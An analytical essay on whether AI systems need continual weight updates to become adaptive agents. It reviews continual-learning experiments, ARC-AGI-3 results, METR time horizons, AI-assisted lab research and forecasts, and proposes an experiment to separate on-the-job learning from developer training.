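| Reinforcement learning | GRPO | All the weights, favouring the better answers in a group of attempts |
| Reinforcement learning | SDPO | All the weights, favouring the model's own high-scoring answers over its low-scoring ones |
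| Compression | Cartridges | A small trained memory attached to a frozen model |
| Compression | In-place test-time training | Some weights while the model reads each input, followed by a reset |

After each stage the researchers test the model on the questions for every stage, including those it hasn't reached. Let R(i, k) be its accuracy on stage k's questions once it has learned from i stages, so that R(0, k) is the accuracy of the untrained model. With K stages in all,

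backward transfer = Σ [R(K, k) − R(k, k)] / (K − 1), for k from 1 to K − 1

forward transfer = Σ [R(k − 1, k) − R(0, k)] / (K − 1), for k from 2 to K

Backward transfer compares the final accuracy on each earlier stage with the accuracy just after the model learned it, so a negative value means forgetting. Forward transfer compares the model's accuracy on a stage just before training on it begins with the untrained model's accuracy on that stage, so a positive value means earlier learning helped with the new stage.

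Suppose a model learns to use tools, then finance, then biology. Its tools score falls from 60 right after the tools stage to 55 at the end of training, and its finance score falls from 70 right after the finance stage to 50. Backward transfer is the average of these changes, −5 and −20, which is −12.5. Its finance score rises from 40 before any training to 44 just before the finance stage, and its biology score rises from 50 before any training to 53 just before the biology stage. Forward transfer is the average of these gains, 4 and 3, which is 3.5.

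Neither number measures how much a model learned within a stage. A model that never changed would score zero on both, which is a better backward transfer score than the learner's. But it would score 40 on finance, while the learner finished with 50 even after forgetting.

### Results for four kinds of change

The first test used the three subjects in that example, with 500 training questions for each. GEPA raised the finance score by almost 40% but lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. ACE was slightly more stable. Only self-distillation finished all three subjects at or above the untrained model's level. The compression methods forgot less than the prompt editors but never improved steadily.

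Some of GEPA's loss may have come from formatting errors. Each subject had its own required answer format, and an answer in the wrong format scored zero. A prompt rewritten to format biology answers correctly could easily cause formatting errors in the financial answers, even if the model could still do the calculations.

The second test covered facts that had changed. The researchers compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026 and extracted entries that differed, such as the name of a city twinned with São Paulo. They also kept 50 unchanged facts to see whether learning the new facts made the model worse at recalling the unchanged ones. The score is the share of answers that overlap closely enough with the right one.

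GEPA reached the highest score on changed facts, 0.24 on the last set, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. Self-distillation caused a larger drop on unchanged facts, from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO did best among the methods that update weights. On changed facts it averaged 1.6 points above the untrained model, with a best gain of 6.2 points, and its score on unchanged facts did not fall. The researchers call the failure to replace an outdated belief "catastrophic memorizing".

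These numbers are not very reliable. With 50 unchanged facts, GEPA's fall from 0.32 to 0.26 is a difference of only three facts. Many of the supposed changes were also just reformatted entries or reordered lists. When the researchers filtered these out and gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the damage to unchanged facts largely disappeared, but so did most of the learning. On the changed facts, fine-tuning and self-distillation did no better than the untrained model. Only SDPO and GRPO improved, from 0.17 to about 0.22 on the last set.

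The models probably learned so little partly because they received so little training. Each stage went through its 500 examples once, in about 16 updates, whereas Lin and colleagues trained on 64 paraphrases of every fact. The self-distillation here also differs from the method of Shenfeld and colleagues, whose teacher was given the correct answer. In the Berkeley version, the teacher is the model from the previous stage, which has learned only the old fact, so it is unsurprising that the method preserves skills well but hinders corrections.

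In the third test, the model read US companies' annual regulatory filings and predicted whether each company's shares would rise or fall over the next 30 days. It trained on about 500 filings a year, in order from 2015 to 2020. The untrained model was right about half the time. With self-distillation, accuracy stayed near 50% on past years but rose to about 62% on future years. Cartridges stayed at 55 to 58% on both. GRPO and the prompt editors got worse on future years. GRPO reinforces whichever answers earned a reward, and share prices often move for reasons unrelated to the filing.

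The 62% seems to rest on only 50 filings, because the researchers held back 50 for each year and only 2020 remains after the model has trained on 2019. That means 31 correct answers, and coin tosses would do at least that well about 6% of the time. A model that mostly gave one answer could also beat 50% in a year when most shares moved the same way. I'd call this result suggestive at most, though the steadiness of Cartridges across the whole series adds some support.

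In the fourth test, an agent worked inside web applications on chains of steps, each dependent on the one before. In Gmail, for example, it might create a label, rename it and then attach the renamed label to an email. A program inspected the application after every step, so the agent got no credit for falsely claiming success. On three-step chains, an ACE playbook raised the success rate of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from 32.4% to 46.5%. Fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter model on a stronger model's successful runs raised its rate on three-step chains from zero to 40%. Almost all attempts failed on ten-step chains, where the fine-tuned model succeeded 6.7% of the time.

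Both kinds of learning helped, but the two results come from different models, so they don't show which method is better. The researchers also didn't set aside separate chains for testing the playbook, so part of its gain may come from advice about the same tasks they used to score the agent.

A larger context window alone did not help much. The researchers ran several other models on the same chains without any learning. On three-step Gmail chains, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which accepts a million tokens, succeeded 7% of the time, compared with 30% for DeepSeek-V3.2, which accepts 128,000.

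The researchers warn against reading their results as a ranking of methods. They used small models, and ran Qwen3-8B without its reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem before answering. Learning from a prompt is one of the abilities that improve most with model size, so tests on small models probably understate what prompts can do. They may also understate the benefits of self-distillation, since Shenfeld and colleagues found larger gains in larger models. In the first three tests, the models were updated between stages on tidy batches of labelled examples, whereas an assistant in use gets one conversation at a time, with no signal that the subject has changed.

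### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3, the interactive version of the ARC benchmark, comes closer to testing learning during use. It consists of small turn-based games with no instructions. The player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and then win. ARC Prize keeps some games hidden so that developers can't build the solutions into their systems.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, counts every action a player takes when first encountering a game, whether to explore or to carry out a plan. The fewer actions a system needs compared with a person, the higher its score. Thinking between moves does not affect the score. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the ratio of human to system actions is squared, so a system that needs 100 actions where a person needs 10 gets 1%, not 10%.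 The person used for comparison was the second-best of ten first-time players.

When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, people had solved all 135 environments without instructions, and every leading model scored below 1%. By December, the results had changed completely.

| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | With reasoning kept between moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | |
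| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

The December figures come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The two columns of scores differ in the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and keeps its records, and neither harness changes the model's weights. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness lets a model carry forward any notes it writes, while the other also preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves and condenses old material when the record gets long.

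OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. The overall scores in the table come from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The gap between them is closer to fivefold than the threefold in OpenAI's title, presumably because OpenAI measured from a different starting score.

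François Chollet said that testers should not use a harness that was built for the benchmark or contains knowledge of it, but that they could use general settings any customer can switch on, if they report them along with the cost. That seems right for judging what AGI requires. People who ask whether a frozen model can learn are asking about a working system, and it would be odd to test one that discards its own reasoning after every move.

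GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels when its reasoning was kept. It wrote down each game's rules as logical statements, in a shorthand it invented, and used them to plan. So it learned the games without any change to its weights, storing what it learned as text and reasoning.

Keeping the reasoning also made the test cheaper. At the highest reasoning effort, the run with notes alone cost $26,098 and the run that kept the reasoning cost $17,332. At medium effort, the costs were $48,090 and $19,285. A model that forgets a rule has to work it out again, which adds to the cost. Dollars are only a rough guide to energy, but in this case learning during use saved money without any change to the weights.

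Alexis Fox and co-authors won the 2026 contest's best paper prize for another form of external memory. Their method gives the model a complete record of what it has seen and done, which it searches by writing code.

ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test whether learning lasts. Meinert and colleagues point out that its levels are separate, that the player can reset them, and that what happens in one level has no lasting consequences in the next. They rate the benchmark as not testing at all whether an agent keeps old abilities while acquiring new ones. An agent could score 100% without retaining anything it learned after the test ends.

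### Learning or prior knowledge?

A high score on a test of learning can come from knowledge the system had before the test began, including knowledge that people supplied. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known ARC-AGI-3 environment with a handwritten harness, but it scored zero on an unfamiliar environment.

Knowledge in the weights is harder to detect. *ARC Prize 2025* equates efficiency in actions with efficiency in learning, but a player may also need fewer actions because they knew more at the start. Someone who has played hundreds of puzzle games will need fewer moves in a new one than someone who has played none, and may learn less from it.

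Meinert and colleagues raise this problem about a game they designed, which never restarts. The player moves around a large grid, eating coloured beans to stave off hunger and thirst. A salty bean relieves hunger at once but reduces the player's water ten steps later, so it is worth eating only if the player has a watery bean ready. Eaten beans never grow back, so the player has to keep moving, and the colours that mark each flavour vary by region, so it has to keep learning.

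They conjecture that a large enough agent built on a language model could win anyway, but they leave the testing of agents to future work. They would accept the win as valid behaviour but as weak evidence of continual learning if "a frozen model arrived with most of the solution", or if it replaced learning with an enormous amount of computation.

They propose that developers disclose what the system trained on, any practice it had in the simulator, and whether its weights or saved state changed during the test. Developers should also report how fast it learned during the test separately from what it cost to develop, give its size, storage and running costs, and compare it with simpler systems. A compact system that picked up the skill during the test would be more convincing than a giant one. Faisal reports a somewhat similar result on ARC-AGI-2, the earlier version with static puzzles,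 where a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard.

Disclosure helps, but an experiment would be better. Researchers could run the same agent twice and erase its notes and context during one of the runs. If its score doesn't fall, nothing it had learned during the run affected its score. Researchers did much the same to a robot hand that was solving a Rubik's cube, and the hand slowed down.

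The two ARC-AGI-3 setups partly provide this control. GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort scored 98.6% when it kept its reasoning and 62.7% with notes alone, so at least 35.9 points depended on something it carried from move to move. Some of what it carried was probably half-finished plans, which are a kind of memory but not really learning.

Another control would be to change a rule partway through. If the button that moved a piece left began to move it right, an agent relying on what it already knew would keep making the same mistake, while one that was learning would recover after a move or two. Designers could also choose rules that contradict common sense, such as keys that lock doors, so that prior knowledge would hurt performance.

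This makes sense only up to a point. Meinert and colleagues acknowledge that guessing the flavour of a new green bean from experience with a red one is the kind of transfer they want to see, and that no sharp line separates it from prior preparation. Adults who play ARC-AGI-3 also arrive with decades of experience of objects, doors and goals. A system that knows almost everything in advance spoils a test of learning, but it is a possible counterexample to the claim that AGI needs to learn continually, provided that it still copes with situations it wasn't prepared for.

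### When did the weights have to change?

Frozen models did not need to update their weights to do well on short, unfamiliar tasks. The strongest evidence is ARC-AGI-3, where their scores rose from under 1% to about 100% in nine months because the models improved and so did the ways of keeping their own reasoning.

The Berkeley researchers conclude that prompt-based methods alone are insufficient in most of their settings, "calling for actual learning". Their results support this for the prompt methods they tested on a small model. The results don't show that a frozen model with good external memory would have failed.

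GEPA lost its financial skill because it carried a single prompt through the three subjects and rewrote it at each stage. Since a prompt is just text, a system could have saved a copy of the finance prompt before starting on biology and restored it for financial questions. The system would need a way to recognise which prompt to use for each question, which would be easy with subjects this different but harder for an assistant whose tasks overlap.

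The test of changed facts also leaves out the most obvious alternative, since none of the eight methods looks anything up. A frozen model that could search the February copy of Wikipedia would only have to find the page on São Paulo and read it. I see nothing in these experiments that favours storing single facts in weights when people have already written them down.

The company filings provide the strongest case for training. Each filing gives only a faint signal about the share price, and the pattern emerges only across thousands of documents. By the end, the filings came to about 37 million tokens, far more than any model in the study could read at once, and it's hard to see how someone could write down a pattern that no single document shows. Even here, Cartridges did well with the model's own weights frozen, by training an attached memory the size of about 2,000 tokens. Gradient descent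 had to adjust something, but it didn't have to be the model itself.

A short instruction might have worked too. The researchers found that a simple rule, reading only seven sections of each filing, would have made money before the pandemic. GEPA never found this rule, though the prompt had room for it, and wrote generic advice about financial analysis instead. A stronger model might search better.

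The filings test is close to the experiment needed to address the dispute. An employee who processes 30,000 tokens each working day would take about five years to get through 37 million. Researchers could test a frontier model on that much material in three versions: one with a searchable archive, one with the archive and an attached memory like Cartridges, and one that also updates its own weights. None of these studies ran a strong model for that long in any of the three versions.

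## Can scale alone produce an adaptive agent?

People who ask whether scale is enough lack long experiments on strong models, so they have to rely on what models have done as developers spent more on them. They also use "scale" to mean at least four different things, and the claim that scale alone cannot produce AGI is far more plausible for some of these meanings than for others.

### Four meanings of "scale"

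More pretraining means more parameters, more text, and more computation used to predict that text. This gives the model more knowledge at release, but its weights still do not change afterwards.

More reinforcement learning gives a model more practice at tasks that a program can mark, such as maths problems or code that has to pass tests. Developers train the model to be more likely to repeat what it did in its successful attempts. Amodei says that scores on maths contests rise with the logarithm of training time. If ten times as much practice lifts a score from 50% to 60%, reaching 70% takes a hundred times the original amount. Scores can therefore keep rising with more training while the electricity for it gets harder to find.

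Developers can also scale what surrounds a model by lengthening its context, adding tools, storing more notes or running more copies together. The weights stay the same, but the system can retain much more information from one day to the next.

Finally, developers can scale a new learning algorithm by running it with more computation, an approach Sutton famously advocates. His 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argued that general methods that can use ever more computation, such as search and learning, eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. In the interview with Sequoia Capital, he calls large language models both a good and a bad example of the lesson. They put enormous computation to use by absorbing the whole internet, but the internet is finite and the world is much bigger than what people have written about it. He adds that the lesson was never an argument against sophisticated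 algorithms.

Amodei drew a different conclusion from similar observations. In his 2017 document "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", he argued that clever new methods matter very little and listed seven things that do matter: computation, the quantity of data, its breadth, the length of training, a goal that can keep scaling, and two conditions that keep the calculation numerically stable.

The claim that scale is not enough means that more pretraining and more reinforcement learning won't be sufficient on their own. It leaves room for new learning algorithms, which Sutton himself wants to scale up. The disputed case is a model with frozen weights that has a long context, tools and notes. If adding these counts as scale, the claim is strong and could easily turn out false. Otherwise it may be true, but it matters less, because engineers can add all of them without finding a way to update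 weights safely.

### What the sceptics think is missing

Sutton's impression is that the fluent use of language makes up "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence". He thinks the main missing ability is learning how the world works and then planning with that knowledge. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, could plan, but people had given it the rules of the game. Programs that search for mathematical proofs are likewise given the rules for which steps are legal. Sutton knew of no system that had learned its own model of the world and then planned with it, and Javed narrowed this claim to systems that plan with concepts they discovered themselves.

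Javed also doubts that developers can fill the gap with artificial practice material, because people have to decide which material is worth generating. When an interviewer pointed out that some self-driving companies train mostly in simulation, he answered that engineers had to keep correcting the simulators after the cars started driving on real roads, and that he would rather the cars did this themselves.

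The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave Amodei a more everyday example in a February 2026 interview, which he published as *We are near the end of the exponential*. Patel's video editors spend months learning what his audience likes, what he likes, and which trade-offs to make between the two. He had tried language models on simpler jobs, such as picking the best clips from a transcript, and found that they did perhaps a seven-out-of-ten job. A person who started at seven would improve with his feedback, but he had no comparable way to help the model improve, so he still hired people.

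The November 2025 forum post that contrasted AlphaStar's 60,000 years of practice with a professional player's 23 went much further. Its author put the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at well under 1 in 1,000, and perhaps under 1 in 10,000. One reason was that research is among the most changeable jobs, so a system that cannot adapt from a small amount of data could not do it. Another was that the author could find no correct new idea in any scientific field among the trillions of words that language models had produced. The author also thought that updating the weights would not help much, since a system that learned 2,500 times more slowly than a person would still be too slow.

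### Amodei's reply

Amodei concedes that models are less sample-efficient than people, since they train on trillions of tokens and no person sees trillions of words. He attributes this to models starting from random weights, whereas a baby inherits a brain that evolution has already organised. He suggests that pretraining and reinforcement learning fall somewhere between evolution and learning over a lifetime, and that in-context learning falls between what people learn over years and what they pick up in a moment.

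Patel asked why, if models can learn on the fly, companies pay for practice environments that teach them to use a spreadsheet or an office chat program. Amodei answered that the aim is breadth. GPT-1, trained on a narrow collection of fiction, did not generalise well to other kinds of text, but GPT-2, trained on a broad sweep of the web, did. After that, a model given a list of house sizes and prices could continue the pattern, in effect fitting a line to numbers it had never seen. He expects reinforcement learning to generalise in the same way once the practice tasks are varied enough.

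He expects a sufficiently capable AI to do the video editor's job by gathering the context itself. It would watch Patel's earlier interviews, read what viewers wrote about them, study the history of edits and question the staff. This requires a model that can operate a computer reliably. Scores on OSWorld, a test of that skill, had risen from about 15% to 65–70% in 15 months.

His best evidence came from programming. A new engineer might need six months to understand a company's code, but a coding agent reads the code and starts work. He said Anthropic's customers had many complaints about its coding agent, but its lack of a year's experience at their companies was not among the main ones.

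Patel replied that programmers are unusual in having an "external scaffold of memory", since the code records most of what a newcomer has to learn. Amodei took this as a concession, reasoning that if reading the code into the context gives the model what the engineer spent six months learning, then the context was enough in at least one job.

Both are right about code, but they disagree about how many other jobs resemble it. An edit history shows which parts of an interview the editors cut, but it usually doesn't show why, or which cuts Patel later regretted. If the editors wrote down their reasons, they would have the kind of written record that programmers already have in code. But somebody would first have to notice which reasons were worth writing down, and much of an editor's skill is in noticing them.

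Amodei's description of learning leaves out what an editor learns in six months on the job. Neither broad training nor in-context learning replaces that experience. He estimated that a million tokens is days or weeks of reading, and Patel asked how models would reach a hundred million. Amodei called longer contexts an engineering problem, mainly of fitting a model's internal tables into the chips' memory. He suspected that models get worse with long inputs partly because developers train them on shorter ones.

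He then said that broad training plus in-context learning might be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", though he wasn't sure and allowed that gaps might remain. He also saw a good chance that developers would solve continual learning within a year or two, that is, by February 2027 or February 2028. He guessed, at about even odds, that an AI Patel would like as much as an editor with six months' experience was one to three years away. None of these deadlines has passed.

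### What a time horizon measures

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, publishes the best-known record of how far models have come. Its unit is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, contractors with about five years' experience attempt the tasks, agents attempt the same tasks six times each, and METR fits a curve to the results. A curve of this kind has the form

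p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found in November that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025.

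The significance of this depends on whether succeeding half the time is good enough. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that it is not, because unreliability is these systems' main flaw. His objection is strong, because the horizon shrinks quickly as the required success rate rises. Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model METR had measured when he wrote in May 2026, had a horizon of about 16 hours at 50% success and 4 hours at 80%, which corresponds to β = 1. If the same curve held for a model with a 27-hour horizon at 50% success, its horizon would be just under 7 hours at 80%, about 85 minutes at 95%, and about 16 minutes at 99%. The last two figures extend the curve well beyond where anyone has checked it.

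The horizon estimates in hours are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data, allowing for how much people differ in the time they take. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. An error that large would put the 27-hour estimate anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

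For the dispute about learning, METR's choice of tasks matters more than its error bars. METR makes its tasks self-contained so that they are fair to both humans and agents, and compares the agent to a new hire or a freelancer who doesn't know the project. This removes the advantage that Patel's experienced editor would have. The rise from one hour to 27 hours therefore means that models have become much better new hires, but it doesn't show whether they would become good experienced workers.

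It does show some learning, though. METR's typical long task is debugging a complicated system in which each repair exposes another fault that an agent can understand only if it remembers the earlier attempts. An agent that gets through three or four working days of this has to use what it learned along the way. It does so inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and manages its steps, so the result depends on both the model and the scaffold.

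*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarises where models did badly in METR's November update. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results roughly match the small doubt Amodei still had in February about tasks that are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. Novels are still a good example, since AIs remain remarkably bad at writing, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #196*, his survey of the news in late November.

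### Work inside the laboratories

Real jobs are less tidy than METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks by themselves. From March to October, the share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied by type of job, from 79% for watching over a training run to 35% for launching one and 25% for writing the software that serves models to users.

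The low figure for serving software is evidence against explaining coding agents' success entirely by written memory. The agents failed three times in four even though that software is itself written down as code. The tasks may be harder, or engineers may know things about a system under heavy load that are not in the code.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam compared these company figures with the benchmark. After allowing for vague requests and broken tools, he calculated that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real internal tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's chart predicted tasks 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

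Part of the gap depends on whose working time is measured. Naam notes that an expert in a particular field may finish one of METR's tasks up to ten times as fast as the skilled outsiders METR times. At a factor of ten, a job that takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes might take an outsider more than two and a half hours, which would shrink the gap to about threefold. The factor of ten supports the sceptics' case, because it is a rough estimate of how much people gain from experience in their field, and a model that starts each project afresh lacks whatever part of that experience its training didn't include.

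The published figures cannot show whether OpenAI's agents improved because they learned how the company works. OpenAI changed models several times between March and October. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) also reports OpenAI's warning that researchers changed which tasks they delegated. The researchers may have learned which tasks to hand over, which would raise the success rate even if the agents had not changed.

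People still supplied most of the ideas. The researchers who pretrained GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with every idea they considered central. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some researchers described developing ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited the agent with key insights. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents remained weak at research judgment and at planning experiments, and that work they seemed to have finished could need a lot of correction.

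METR studied the same question during 11 weeks of access inside Anthropic. Scores on Anthropic's index of ability had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause. According to Luisa Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess was that about 80% of the speedup came from Anthropic's use of its own AI in research.

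This is evidence against the simplest version of "scale alone", but it is easy to overstate. If progress runs at 1.9 times the old rate, the extra 0.9 is a little under half of the current total, and 80% of that extra is about 38% of the total. The rest includes the old rate of progress, which growth in computation helped to drive. It is also unclear whether the AI-assisted research produced better algorithms, better practice tasks, or fewer wasted runs. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

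METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, so outsiders cannot examine it. Still, there is at least the beginning of an answer to Javed's question about the holiday. If AI already does a growing share of the work of building its successor, the supply of practice material depends less on engineers than it did, though people still ran the process at both companies.

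### What the proofs show

In autumn 2026, AI systems solved mathematical problems that had been open for generations. The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday* reports that an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that had been unsolved for roughly nine decades. In November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted a 17.4-million-line version, which Anthropic then used Claude to shorten to 76,000 lines.

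This disproves the claim that language models never produce a correct new idea. The forum post's author had doubted that even a millionfold increase in training would produce one in any field, but the first took about a year and a far smaller increase.

At ten tokens a line, the proof's 17.4 million lines would fill a million-token context 174 times, though the shorter version, at about 760,000 tokens, would just fit. To produce the longer version, the system must have kept most of its work in files outside the context and come back to it. This is at least partly a success for the third kind of scaling, in which developers build up the memory and tools around a model.

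The proofs don't answer Sutton's main objection, because he had already excluded mathematics from it. Lean shows exactly what follows from each step, so a system using it doesn't have to discover how its world works. No such checker exists for a system dealing with a firm's customers or a patient's illness.

ARC-AGI-3 is a better test of his claim. GPT-6 Astra inferred the rules, noted them in its own shorthand, and used them to plan its moves. That looks very much like learning a model of a world and then planning with it, in concepts the system devised for itself. The worlds are tiny, and Sutton could fairly say that his big world has no levels to finish. But he and Javed said that the field had no example of this, and it now appears to have one, in a system whose weights did not change during play.

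### Getting the same thing right every time

An adaptive agent also has to be dependable at things it can already do. METR reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and succeeded only sometimes on the rest.

Even a small error rate adds up over repeated tries. A model that is right 97% of the time, with random errors, answers the same question correctly five times in a row in only 86% of cases. A person who gets an easy question wrong usually stops making the mistake once someone points it out. A frozen model will make it at the same rate in every new conversation unless the context includes a note about it. METR's six runs of each task are independent, so they can't show whether a model would retain a correction.

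### The forecasters' record

Amodei's record suggests that it is easier to predict what models will do than how they will change work. In 2023 he predicted that within three years it would be hard to tell a model from a well-educated person in an hour's conversation. Patel agreed in February 2026 that this had come true, but he had expected such a system to automate large parts of office work, and it had not. In 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of the lines of code within three to six months. He says this happened at Anthropic and among many users of its models, but calls it a very weak criterion, because a company can meet it and still need its engineers.

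The forum post cited AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions on other subjects) in support of a very low probability. Their median date for AGI fell after 2045, but this gives little support to a figure below 0.1%, because a forecaster who gives even odds of AGI by 2050 might easily give 5% or 10% by the end of 2032.

A forecast can also look wrong before it is due. *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, a post from early 2026, reports an earlier median forecast of a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year. A new model reached about 12 hours within weeks, which made the forecast look far too low. By November, the longest horizon was 27 hours on a harder set of tasks, close to the original forecast.

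Forecasts now differ widely. In Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, AI Futures Project forecasters give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. That is at least 350 times the forum post's probability, for a date five years earlier. Zvi thinks some people are overreacting to METR's findings at Anthropic. Naam thinks the forecasters have mistaken performance on benchmarks for the ability to do real work.

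The post's estimate of below 0.1% is very hard to defend now. It rested on the claims that AI produces no new ideas, that reinforcement learning had little further to go, and that a system that can't adapt can't do research. The proofs contradict the first claim. Horizons kept doubling while laboratories did more reinforcement learning, which counts against the second, and agents complete nearly half of the shorter research tasks at OpenAI, which counts against the third. The post's starting observation, that machines need far more experience than people to learn the same thing, still stands, and Amodei agrees with it. Patel's doubt has held up better because it was narrower. He asked for a system he would value as much after six months as an editor who had been there for six months, and no result from 2026 measures that.

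### Skill from training and skill from the job

The evidence that Patel wants would not be hard to collect. An employer could put an agent to work for six months, keep every note and file it made, and then set the same new assignments to four versions of it. Two would use the model from the first day and two the newest one, and one of each pair would have the six months of records. Someone who didn't know which was which would mark the results. With invented scores out of ten, the outcome might look like this:

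| | Without the records | With the records |
|---|---|---|
| Model from the first day | 7.0 | 7.5 |
| Newest model | 8.5 | 9.0 |

In this example, half a point of the gain came from the job and a point and a half came from the developer's training. An employer who saw only the first and last scores, 7 and 9, would think the agent had learned a great deal at work. OpenAI's rise from 23% to 46% is the same kind of comparison, and the assignments also changed.

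If the records helped as much as six months of experience help a human editor, frozen weights would not have prevented adaptation. If the records added nothing while the editor improved from seven to nine, more notes would be unlikely to help, and the next step would be to test a fifth version trained on the records. The assignments should come from work that began after both models finished training, because otherwise the newer model may have read about it. Companies that already run thousands of agents have most of what this experiment needs, including old copies of the models.
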